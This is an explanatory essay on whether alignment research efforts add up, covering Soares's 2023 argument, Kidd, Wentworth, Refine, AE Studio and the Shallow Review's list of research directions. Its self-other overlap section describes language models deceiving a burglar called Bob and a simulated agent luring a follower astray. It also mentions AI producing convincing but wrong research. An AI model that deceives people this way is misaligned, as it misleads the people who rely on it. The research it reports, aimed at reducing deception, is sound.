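Hill and Stein expect a weaker effect in fields without a clear set of unsolved problems, because researchers race on a project only if they agree that it is promising. Much of alignment fits this description. Popular methods such as sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret neural networks, are an exception, because many groups took them up at once.

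Established leaders may even help a young field. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that some early gatekeeping could let researchers share assumptions and build on each other's results. This would help alignment only if the leaders' assumptions were roughly right, and the field has few ways to check them. Outsiders with different assumptions are probably worth more in alignment than in a field whose foundations have survived decades of testing.

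When structural biology was a small field, scientists announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, and others usually left that protein to them. This informal way to avoid duplication broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Alignment may still be small enough for something similar, such as a public list of projects in progress. It would be better not to give anyone exclusive rights to a problem, because a second team with a different method may be the only check on the first.

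## The 2023 dispute over whether alignment researchers' work adds up

A public list of projects would be most useful if alignment researchers often worked on the same thing, but in early 2023 Nate Soares argued that the best of them hardly ever do. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest alignment organisations. He had noticed that every newcomer with the vision and drive to lead research started a new direction and did little to speed up the existing ones.

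Soares said that the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, had gained nothing from each other. In his view, John Wentworth had joined the field without really speeding up either of them, Adam Shimi had not sped up any of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of anyone else he listed. Soares allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who think alike, and that helpers and good administrative support might make a leader about twice as fast. But he had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and all had failed.

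Soares didn't think anyone was making a mistake. In his view, there are a huge number of possible approaches, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and those who do rarely share the same one. He thought other fields had often grown this way, with later generations following whoever turned out to be right, but he worried about how long it takes.

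### Thirty years, however many people

Soares illustrated the worry with what he called a "crappy toy model". In it, every leader's direction succeeds after 30 years of study, so the field gets its solution 30 years after the first leader began, however many other leaders join. If helpers can double a leader's speed, they cut the wait to 15 years. Soares added that real directions take different amounts of time, so new leaders should save at least a little time on average.

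A related essay of his gives a more detailed example, in which aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into five-year pieces that different people can do at once, and the other 100 are split into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Twenty people would need 50 years. Forty would need 25, because four of them could take the long pieces while the other 36 each finished five short ones. Efforts stack perfectly up to this point, but 400 or even 4,000 people would still need 25 years.

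Soares used the example to criticize researchers who make AI more capable and justify this by the alignment research they do along the way. If dangerous AI is 26 years off and their work brings it two years closer, the field won't have enough time to solve alignment, even if they finish all 900 years of divisible work.

Soares thinks that many people can study the behaviour of today's systems at the same time, but that new concepts come slowly. In his view, a field sometimes has to teach a flawed framework to a generation of students, who then know enough to see what is wrong with it and are young enough to replace it. He quoted a remark by Max Planck that Azoulay and colleagues tested by studying what happened after leading life scientists died. Their results only partly support him. The newcomers often brought ideas that already existed elsewhere, so some subfields had needed room for newcomers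 more than a new generation.

### Random lengths and a fixed minimum

Several people replied that the 30-year model leaves out the main benefit of trying many directions, which is that one may succeed early. One person proposed modeling the time each direction takes as exponentially distributed, so that a direction that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next year. If the average is 30 years, a single direction succeeds within t years with probability 1 − e^(−t/30). With n independent directions, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − e^(−nt/30), and the expected wait is 30/n years. Under this model, ten separate directions do exactly as well as ten people whose efforts add up perfectly on one direction.

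Another reply accepted that many directions help but added that each may still need a minimum amount of time. If that minimum is ten years of serial work, after which a direction takes a random time averaging 20 more years, the expected wait for the first of n successes is 10 + 20/n years. The table shows what happens in each model when the field goes from one direction to ten:

| How long each direction takes | Expected years to first success | Chance of success within 10 years | Chance of success within 15 years |
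|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 → 30 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Random, averaging 30 years | 30 → 3 | 28% → 96% | 39% → 99% |
| 10 serial years, then random, averaging 20 more | 30 → 12 | 0% → 0% | 22% → 92% |

The purely random model is too optimistic because it makes a direction as likely to succeed in its first year as in its thirtieth, as if researchers needed no preparation. The 30-year model is too pessimistic, as Soares himself said. The model with a minimum time seems closest to how research works. In that model, ten directions are far better than one if 15 years are left, but no better if only nine years are left, unless some of them have a shorter minimum.

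Adding directions also soon stops saving much time. Going from ten directions to a hundred shortens the expected wait from 12 years to 10.2. Cutting the serial part from ten years to eight would save slightly more time than adding those 90 directions.

All three models assume that every direction eventually works. One reply to Soares said it was more realistic to assume that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody knows which ones until someone checks. Suppose only one in five can ever work, and that those take a random time averaging 30 years. The chance of success within ten years is then about 6 percent with one direction and 44 percent with ten. This is a nearly eightfold improvement, though 44 percent is much lower than the 96 percent chance when all ten directions can work. With the ten-year minimum, going from one direction to ten raises the chance of success within 15 years from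 4 to 36 percent.

Some directions may also produce better results than others. One person who replied had simulated sampling from a distribution in which a few values are enormously larger than the rest, and found that the expected best value grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples. If alignment directions are like that, the best of ten could be nearly ten times as good as a typical one. If their worth instead follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten would be expected to score only 123. Nobody knows which is true of alignment, though people who expect one great breakthrough are in effect assuming the first distribution.

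### Do the directions really stay separate?

Other replies disputed Soares's observation. One commenter pointed out that several groups already worked on mechanistic interpretability and several on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check), and that both areas had grown substantially in the previous few years. The commenter expected promising directions to attract more people over time. If someone had worked on a direction for years without persuading anyone to join, they argued, it might just not be very productive.

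Soares's choice of examples probably exaggerates the problem. He counted only newcomers who could push in a promising direction and excluded those who do incremental work. This likely excludes people who join an existing programme and extend it, leaving those who went their own way. Soares's answer is that he doubts such easily divided work will solve the hard part of alignment. But then the disagreement is about which research is valuable, and counting how many people share a direction can't settle it.

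The field's culture may also discourage researchers from building on each other's work. Academic journals usually expect this of authors, whereas the online forums where much early alignment research appeared reward people for inventing their own terms and methods. One reply argued that the field would have needed years less to understand AI systems that predict their surroundings if it had drawn on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. That claim is hard to check, but if the culture does have this effect, a funder could help, for example by paying for literature reviews, which few researchers enjoy writing.

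Soares mentioned Einstein as someone who set off on his own path, but Einstein learned the geometry he needed for general relativity from Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and old friend. This fits Soares's allowance for helpers better than it fits the picture of a lone genius, and it suggests that the right helper can provide something the leader could not have produced alone.

Perhaps the best reply is that failed research directions help later researchers. Someone who entered alignment in 2023 could read what others had tried and rule out in a week directions that had taken them years to rule out. Early research on electricity added up in this way when Franklin built his theory on the Leyden jar, which other people had invented for their own reasons.

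Soares had made a similar point himself, suggesting that the right approach might be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. But this kind of help is serial, because nobody can learn from a failure until it has happened. If ten directions start together, the researchers on each can't learn much from how the others end. This is a reason to start new directions early and publish failures quickly, but doing so may not help much if dangerous systems arrive within ten years.

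### Buying time

If the serial part is the obstacle, a field can respond by delaying the deadline, and Soares has moved in that direction. *Technical AI Safety Research*, a reference page on the field, quotes MIRI's view in 2024 that the research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" without political intervention. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That call follows fairly directly from the 2023 argument, since a five-year delay gives every serial direction five more years, and no number of extra researchers can do that.

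Faster researchers would also shorten serial work. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, suggested in January 2026 that AI systems might compress decades of technical work into a short period. If a system did each step four times as fast as people, ten years of serial work would take two and a half. But this works only if people can tell whether each step is right, because a mistake in an early step spoils everything built on it.

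### Wentworth on marginal progress

Wentworth, one of the people on Soares's list, gave a different reason why efforts may not add up. In February 2025, posting as johnswentworth, he described some friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. One works on the main problem, the overall route, while another tries to help by working out how to get from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, two towns near the coast. The first friend then realises that they should take the inland motorway, which goes through neither town, so the second friend's answer, though correct, is useless.

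Wentworth argues that people who work on a subproblem before anyone has solved the main problem are guessing what the solution will look like. To be safe, they can choose work that would be useful under nearly any solution, such as finding the way out of the car park.

Suppose a problem has four possible approaches, each equally likely to be right. Each approach has four parts of its own and a fifth that all four share. A researcher who solves the shared part is certain to have helped, while one who solves a part specific to a single approach has a 25 percent chance of having helped. If 17 researchers each solve a different one of the 17 parts, 12 of them will have solved parts that turn out not to be needed, but the field will have every part it needs as soon as someone finds the right approach. Whether this is wasteful depends on how badly the field needs to save time.

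The main objection was that many fields have no big central problem. The objector pointed to research that makes AI systems more capable, where people work separately on improving training data, network designs, training algorithms, code speed and hardware, and no group needs to know what the others are doing. These improvements mostly multiply, so if each of the five makes a system 20 percent more efficient, together they make it about 2.5 times as efficient.

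Wentworth answered that the work divides so neatly only because someone has already solved deep learning's central problem. The objector replied that many people didn't notice when that happened, and some still haven't. Alignment researchers might be in the same position now, so betting on an existing approach could be reasonable even if it isn't obviously enough.

They also disagreed about how far into the future today's work needs to be useful. Wentworth thought it "extremely obvious" that the dominant approach will change before superintelligence, after which much current work would no longer apply. He also thought people can't simply leave the rest to AI systems, because the systems may produce research that looks good to a hurried reader but is wrong. The objector doubted that people need a new approach before they can hand over the work, and thought that careful use of present methods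 could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to about 25 percent. Wentworth granted that someone could try to push today's methods that far, but he thought this very unlikely to happen and wasn't sure it would work even in principle. Both positions, including the 25 percent estimate, are personal judgements.

A mechanical engineer in the discussion said that when engineers develop something new, such as a surgical robot, the hard part is usually finding out what it has to do, and no design will be good if they get this wrong. In a standardised field such as heating and ventilation, people know the requirements, and progress comes from many small improvements. Another participant objected that a surgical robot is a single product, whereas alignment may be more like the whole field of robotics, in which many small advances accumulate. Still, alignment researchers disagree about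 what a solution would have to do, which makes the field look more like the surgical robot. That supports Wentworth's warning, though a small improvement can still be worth making if it makes today's systems safer.

After the exchange, Wentworth continued with his own research direction. In April and May 2025 he offered bounties of $500 or more for answers to mathematical problems from it. Bounties like these are a modest way to make researchers' work add up, because the person who knows the overall plan chooses the subproblem and anyone can then solve it.

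### Kidd's case for more parallel work

About three months after Soares's post, Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that the field should do more work in parallel. He gave five reasons:

- **Time:** existing teams may not have enough serial time before AI becomes dangerous.
- **Variety:** the field should pursue directions that would fail for different reasons.
- **Uncertainty:** a pre-paradigmatic field needs more plans, especially for the worst case.
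- **Leadership:** new funders want to start organisations, and if they can't find knowledgeable people who care about safety, they may choose worse leaders.
- **Size:** organisations should stay small, because one that grows beyond what its managers can handle loses its focus.

The argument from time is weaker than it looks, because if existing teams can't finish in time, new teams that start later on equally long work can't either. New teams help only if some find a shorter path. The argument from variety seems the best of the five, provided that the directions rest on different assumptions. The arguments about leadership and size concern how organisations work and would hold even if Soares were right about everything else.

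Kidd and Soares both think that people who can lead a direction are rare and that helpers are easier to find. Soares concludes that adding leaders won't save much time, while Kidd concludes that the field should try hardest to produce leaders. Kidd described contributors as "a serial bottleneck" and leads as "a parallel bottleneck", meaning that more contributors speed up existing directions and more leads make new ones possible.

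If every direction needs one lead and at least five contributors, a field with six leads and 60 contributors can run six directions with ten contributors each. Another 60 contributors would make the teams larger without adding a direction, while six more leads would double the number of directions without any new contributors.

### Is there a shortage of research leaders?

The memo's evidence was mostly what Kidd had observed. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. MIRI had long had a hiring freeze but took on five people at once when a researcher with his own research direction arrived. Few new organisations had started, despite great interest in the field. Contributors were easier to find because programming courses could train many of them without taking up the time of scarce alignment researchers.

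Kidd also explained why alignment badly needs research leads. In most sciences, junior researchers can soon find out by experiment whether an idea is good. Alignment has less of this feedback, so someone has to keep checking, as AI systems change, whether a project still addresses a real danger. Some alignment work can also make AI more capable, and deciding whether to do or publish such work takes experience.

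*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues including Kidd, reported on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. It distinguished three types of people: connectors, who invent new directions; iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing one; and amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted iterators, and growing ones with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers above all. Hardly any wanted connectors. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers also said they would prefer more proposals on a few existing directions to many speculative new ones.

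This may not contradict the memo, because employers' wishes are a poor guide to how many directions a field needs. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it has little use for someone with a different one. If every organisation hires sensibly for its own purposes, nobody hires people to start new directions. The shortage of managers fits what Kidd had written about Redwood. A "research lead" both chooses a direction and supervises people, and the employers in these interviews mainly lacked people who could supervise.

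MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that senior researchers who could supervise others were still scarce. Organisations had money and many applicants, but they turned away promising juniors because nobody had time to train them. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the day-to-day experiments. MATS trains researchers, so it gains if funders believe there is a shortage. Its account would be more convincing with figures on how long senior posts stay empty.

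Some of Kidd's own figures are harder to reconcile with the shortage. According to his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), applications from prospective MATS mentors were growing by about 50 percent a year, while the number of working researchers grew by 25 percent. At those rates, mentor applications per working researcher would double in about four years. In the comments on the essay, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Either most applicants aren't good enough to lead, or the programme has too few places for those who are. More training would help in the first case, and more money for new teams in the second.

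Critics of the essay were more worried about quality. Kidd had written that he didn't really understand the fear that fast growth would dilute the field, since programmes and funders can always raise their standards. One critic answered that people who don't get in will start working against the selection process, and that many recent MATS participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected that description and noted that mentors' ratings of participants had risen. The critic suspected this was because more mentors now wanted only programming and machine-learning skill. Another critic complained that MATS had replaced nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problem with others whose problems were easy but useless.

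The outside figures can't settle this, because an acceptance rate can fall just because more people apply. But the complaint matters for the number of independent directions, because mentors pass on their own assumptions. If a programme picks mentors mainly from popular directions, it may train many new leads whose projects would all fail for the same reason.

Kidd has since become more cautious about new directions. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he still wanted a broad portfolio and more bets. But he called the central ideas "our actual best bets" and thought it would be counterproductive for a strong iterator to leave those ideas to invent a new paradigm. He expected most new directions to come from experts in other fields and people who had spent years thinking about alignment. He still saw a shortage of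 people who could quickly become managers and leads, and described teams in which one person supervised as many as 18 others.

This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, and it makes the 2023 proposal slower to carry out. Yams and colleagues found that connectors usually need a long time, much of it spent arguing with experienced researchers, before they produce anything useful. That delay is also serial, so if someone needs five years to become a lead and their new direction then needs ten years of serial work, the direction can't succeed before year 15, however many others start alongside them.

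## Refine and AE Studio: two attempts to create new directions

The year before the dispute, Adam Shimi, one of the researchers on Soares's list, had tried to train people to start new research directions. He worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and ran a three-month programme there called Refine. He explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach seemed to him like a full solution, so he wanted many more people to work on the problem from different angles.

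Shimi thought the usual way of training researchers worked against this. Newcomers mostly learned from a mentor and absorbed the mentor's "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. These assumptions made it hard for them to explore very different approaches. Those without a mentor got almost no feedback. Others never started because they wrongly believed they first had to know the whole literature or master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning.

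### Three months at Refine

Shimi mentored Refine's participants himself, as a generalist who would comment on any approach instead of teaching his own. He selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. He took Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. A charitable fund paid for the programme, including a stipend, travel and housing.

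Starting in August 2022, the participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people study alignment. For the next ten weeks, each repeatedly proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If it seemed worth pursuing, they developed it. Otherwise, they wrote up what they had learned and started on another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

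The participants were still exposed to existing assumptions, because before the programme began they read essays by five researchers already established in the field, including Christiano, Soares and Wentworth. The essays did give them more views to choose from than a single mentor would.

### None out of five

Shimi reported the outcome that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Refine had aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he scored it 0 out of 5 by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Conjecture planned no further rounds.

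He first blamed the applicant pool. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers come from. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he could not expect a linguist or a sociologist to apply. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, had also had trouble reaching social scientists. He also wished he had selected more strongly for people who wanted to start on alignment immediately, could cope with working alone, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He thought the programme should have started with a tour of current research and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

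These remedies are hard to combine, because a programme probably can't recruit real outsiders and also expect results within three months. A sociologist with no background in alignment would need longer than that to produce anything useful, and a tour of current research is one way newcomers pick up its assumptions.

Shimi was pleased with much else. The participants published about 25 posts and met many researchers, some of whom told him that the group had come to understand the problem deeply. In a survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

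By then, though, he doubted that he had aimed at the right thing, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. He thought this might be reasonable if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own, but he did have one. That explains why he went back to his own research, but it is a weaker reason for the field to stop looking for new directions, since most people who could run such a programme don't have a plan they believe in.

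### The participants since then

Shimi judged Refine within weeks of its end, which was early because people who invent research directions usually take a long time to produce anything. At least four of the five participants stayed in or near the field.

In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel helped to launch developmental interpretability, a research direction proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). Its researchers study how structures form inside a neural network during training, partly with a mathematical theory of learning called singular learning theory. They hope to notice the beginnings of deception or misaligned values early enough to intervene. Kosoy later called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting directions in alignment. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in Shallow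 Review's catalogue of alignment research, lists the area as having 10 to 50 full-time staff.

If that counts as a radically different direction, Refine's success rate might be one in five. But Gietelink Oldenziel had three co-authors who had not been at Refine, and the mathematics was older than the programme, so the direction might well have started without Refine.

Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that tries to mathematically define a goal that would be safe to give to a superintelligence. The plan is Orthogonal's own, but Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the organisation largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. If that model is wrong, both organisations could fail for the same reason.

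At Refine, Chin studied what AI safety could learn from safety engineering. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*, he then helped found the AI Standards Lab, where he turns research into text for technical standards, for example to support the European Union's AI Act. He brought an outside idea into the field, but applied it more to governance than to alignment research.

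Linsefors is listed as a mentor at AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026 whose organisers had complaints about mentoring similar to Shimi's. They thought good mentors were scarce and that learning under one discourages people from leading. The thirty participants mostly taught each other, using an app in which anyone could offer to explain a topic. The organisers told them not to aim for results, but at first the participants didn't believe this and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. Asked how strongly they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic about a programme that missed its target, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone will start a new direction.

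### Training within existing directions

Shimi contrasted Refine with MATS, which he called an "accelerated PhD" because its participants work under established researchers on those researchers' topics. MATS's organisers say they support a "diverse portfolio" of directions that might be useful in different circumstances. These have included interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, mathematical theories of agents and research on preventing AI arms races.

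Both descriptions can be right. A training programme that creates no new direction can make a field more varied by sending people to the smaller existing ones. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers work on one direction and the other 20 are spread over four others. If a programme trains 50 more people and divides them equally among the five directions, the largest direction's share falls from 80 to 60 percent. If it divides them in proportion to the directions' current sizes, the share stays at 80 percent. So the choice of mentors matters more than whether the programme has them.

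However, choosing among existing mentors can't add a direction that nobody in the field has thought of. By the end of 2022, Shimi thought MATS was doing a great job and would take up some of Refine's ideas, but he didn't expect it to reach people with very different backgrounds.

### AE Studio's many attempts

AE Studio, a Los Angeles software consultancy that then had about 150 staff, entered the field in 2023. It had been putting its profits into brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, partly in the hope that enhanced humans could solve alignment. When its founders came to expect advanced AI sooner, they decided to work on alignment directly, through what they called neglected approaches.

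AE Studio based the programme on a calculation. If each of 100 unexplored approaches has an independent 1 percent chance of being crucial, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99 percent. The company therefore planned to take "many shots on goal".

The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and AE Studio also assumed independence for simplicity. The calculation gives the chance that a crucial approach exists among the 100, but somebody still has to try it. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has 15 full-time staff. If each idea takes three people two years, the staff can try five at a time and will need 40 years to get through 100. If one person can rule out a bad idea in a month, they will need less than seven months. The plan therefore depends on tests that take little time and labour,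 and alignment has few of them.

AE Studio's first list had ten ideas. Each had to have a reasonable chance of helping, be underexplored, and suit the company's skills. Five drew on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, such as using brain signals to train AI systems, and four were about recruiting, business or policy rather than research. The company also offered small prizes for other people's suggestions and considered searching the alignment literature by computer for neglected topics.

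Because these ideas draw on neuroscience, they are fairly independent of the rest of the field, but less independent of each other. If knowledge of the human brain doesn't help much in aligning machines, several of them will fail together. An idea may also be neglected for good reason, as one of AE Studio's researchers acknowledged in the discussion of the post.

One reader pointed out that some of the ideas could do harm. For instance, a system trained on brain signals might learn to manipulate those signals instead of serving the person. Trying more ideas raises the chance of an accident as well as a success. If each of 100 ideas has a 0.2 percent chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. AE Studio agreed that the risks were real and said it would drop ideas whose dangers it couldn't avoid. It expected its work to add little to the advance of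 AI because others were already moving so fast.

### Self-other overlap

The company's best-known idea from this list came from research on empathy. The brain's responses to one's own distress and to another person's overlap more in unusually altruistic people than in others, and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create a similar overlap in language models. They hoped that a model that represents other people much as it represents itself would deceive them less.

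The training works on pairs of prompts:

1. One prompt tells the model that it wants to steal some item and begins to ask which room it would suggest to itself. The other is the same except that "Bob" replaces the model.
2. The model processes both, and the program records the numbers that come out of the attention part of one chosen layer. (Attention is the mechanism that combines information from different words.)
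3. The program calculates how far apart the two sets of numbers are. If they are a₁ to aₘ for the first prompt and b₁ to bₘ for the second, the loss is their mean squared difference, (1/m) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².
4. It adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce this loss, and repeats.

Nobody tells the model which answer is honest. The model would presumably direct itself to the room with the valuable item, so if it processes the question about Bob in the same way, it should direct Bob there too. Unlike methods that train on human ratings, this one can't fail through raters mistaking a deceptive answer for an honest one.

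In the main test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob, and both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the room with the cheap object. They also tried two stories that the training prompts did not cover, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the share of deceptive answers:

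| Test | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest instead of training | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, before → after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room, before → after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |

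The training took little computing power and lowered the larger models' scores by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a ten-point test of general ability. But Mistral, the smallest model, answered almost the same way in the treasure hunt after training, so it seems to have learned something narrower than honesty.

The larger models may have too. In all these stories, the honest answer is to say where the valuable thing is. A model could pass by learning to do that whenever someone asks for a recommendation, without caring more about the other person. A better test would include situations where honesty requires something else, such as admitting a mistake. The prompts also gave the models a thief's goal, and a model that plays a thief when told to may behave differently from one that deceives for its own reasons.

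There is also some doubt about whether greater overlap caused the change. Across the layers that process each word separately, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt fell by 27 percent in Mistral and 47 percent in CalmeRys, but not in Gemma. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers and found a fall of about 30 percent. That is weaker confirmation, because the training had directly targeted the output of an attention layer.

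A second experiment used two simple simulated agents. The leader knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and the other agent followed it. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the leader for luring the follower to the wrong landmark. They then trained it for greater overlap while keeping that reward, and it came to behave more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. Measuring overlap also distinguished deceptive leaders from honest ones in 94 percent of cases with a few hundred episodes of data, and in every case with more. These agents had two layers of 64 artificial neurons each, so the result is only weak evidence that measuring overlap would expose a deceptive language model.

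The most common criticism is that an assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. Someone who asks for coffee wants the assistant to bring them a cup, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested this by asking the models where Bob would think an object was after he and the model had seen it in different places. Two of the models still answered perfectly, and CalmeRys was right 95 percent of the time. This shows that modest training leaves the distinction mostly intact, though stronger training might not. Critics also expect a very capable system to notice that it differs from other people and perhaps undo the training. That objection applies to most kinds of training, so it isn't a reason to prefer the established ones.

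### From neglected ideas to a laboratory partnership

AE Studio's most prominent result of 2026 came from a line of work that was not on its original list. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic on a way to store dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a language model. For each sensitive subject, such as virology, they add a small module to every layer. When the model trains on virology texts, the program updates the virology modules more often than the general weights. A company could later delete these modules for ordinary users and keep them for an approved laboratory.

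In a test with four sensitive subjects, one model trained this way could replace five models trained on different selections of data. Deleting the modules removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on it, and malicious retraining did not easily restore it. Four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, which would otherwise take 16 training runs. An existing technique did about as well in the main tests, but the modules worked better when combined and when half the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

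This work is solid and useful, but it is a weak example of a neglected direction. It extends gradient routing, a method that other researchers had already developed and that one of its authors at Anthropic had worked on before. Another group developed a similar technique at the same time. The work also mainly addresses misuse by people rather than AI systems with the wrong aims. AE Studio seems to have contributed engineers to a promising idea that needed them, which is closer to adding contributors than to adding a direction.

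In late 2026 AE Studio still argued for taking many shots on goal. It also lobbied officials in Washington and had won approval to offer its research on several American defence and intelligence marketplaces. It was now looking for methods with what it calls a "negative alignment tax", meaning that they make a model both safer and more capable. Companies would have a reason to adopt such methods without any pressure. But this requirement excludes safety methods that reduce performance, and the methods that meet it might bring dangerous systems closer, which was Soares's complaint about research that advances both safety and capabilities.

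### How to test such programmes

Refine chose people and hoped they would find new directions, while AE Studio chose ideas and assigned staff to them. AE Studio produced a more unusual direction, perhaps because its staff came from neuroscience, while Refine recruited among people who already read about alignment. This explanation is consistent with Azoulay and colleagues' finding that outsiders brought new ideas into biomedical subfields. But AE Studio also had more money, more people and several years instead of three months, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences led to the result.

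Refine also had too few participants to show that such programmes fail. If each participant had a one in five chance of producing a radically different direction, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. AE Studio's programme is even harder to judge by its results. If each of its ten ideas had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, all ten would fail about 90 percent of the time, even if the reasoning behind the programme were sound. A public record of which ideas it tried, what each cost and why it dropped them would be more informative than its successes.

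A training programme with more good applicants than places could properly test whether it leads people to start new directions. It could choose among those applicants by lottery and, several years later, have judges who don't know who attended count how many people in each group had started one. If 5 percent would do so anyway and the programme raised this to 20 percent, the test would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At five people a round, Refine would have needed 15 rounds, while a seminar the size of AFFINE would need three.

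## The Alignment Project: public money spread across sixty projects

Refine and AE Studio both tried to add directions to a field whose existing ones are hard to count. The fullest list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers about 70 directions over the year to November 2025. Some of its staff estimates are:

| Direction | What its researchers do | Full-time staff |
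|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train a model on feedback about its output | Over 500 "in some sense" |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a network performs | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Separate a network's internal signals into single concepts | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to do harm | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Look for concepts that very different minds would share | 1–10 |
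| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |

Arb Research calls the review shallow because its writers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each. They collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them with software and a language model, sorted the rest by hand and asked 50 researchers for a quick check. The review's *Methodology* page describes this sorting in detail but gives no procedure for estimating staff, and many of the staff estimates span a factor of ten. According to the page, work can count as one direction because it has similar methods or aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. The writers also split and merged many entries, so another team could easily have counted a different number of directions.

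The size of the whole field is just as uncertain. Organisations' websites suggest that about 620 people at 68 organisations worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many people as in 2022. That total includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, whereas Arb Research's figure in the table's first row is 500. Arb Research counted the teams that turn a raw language model into a well-behaved product. The total of 620 leaves out most of those people, along with many university researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

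### Directions that share an assumption

The review lists 62 research directions, not counting evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do. Of the 62, 39 involve controlling the behaviour of current models or understanding how they work inside. Most of this research assumes that the systems that will matter resemble today's language models.

The assumption can fail in two ways. Future systems might work on different principles, so tools for examining today's networks may not apply to them. Or they might be language models too, but so capable that training methods suited to weak models fail. Interpretability could still work in the second case, since a very capable network might be readable. Iterative alignment probably could not work in either case. According to Arb Research, its supporters also assume, among other things, that abilities improve smoothly, that models cannot easily deceive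 without practice, and that they learn roughly human concepts.

Language models have kept improving, which makes it more plausible that future systems will resemble them. That progress is much weaker evidence that today's training methods will keep working.

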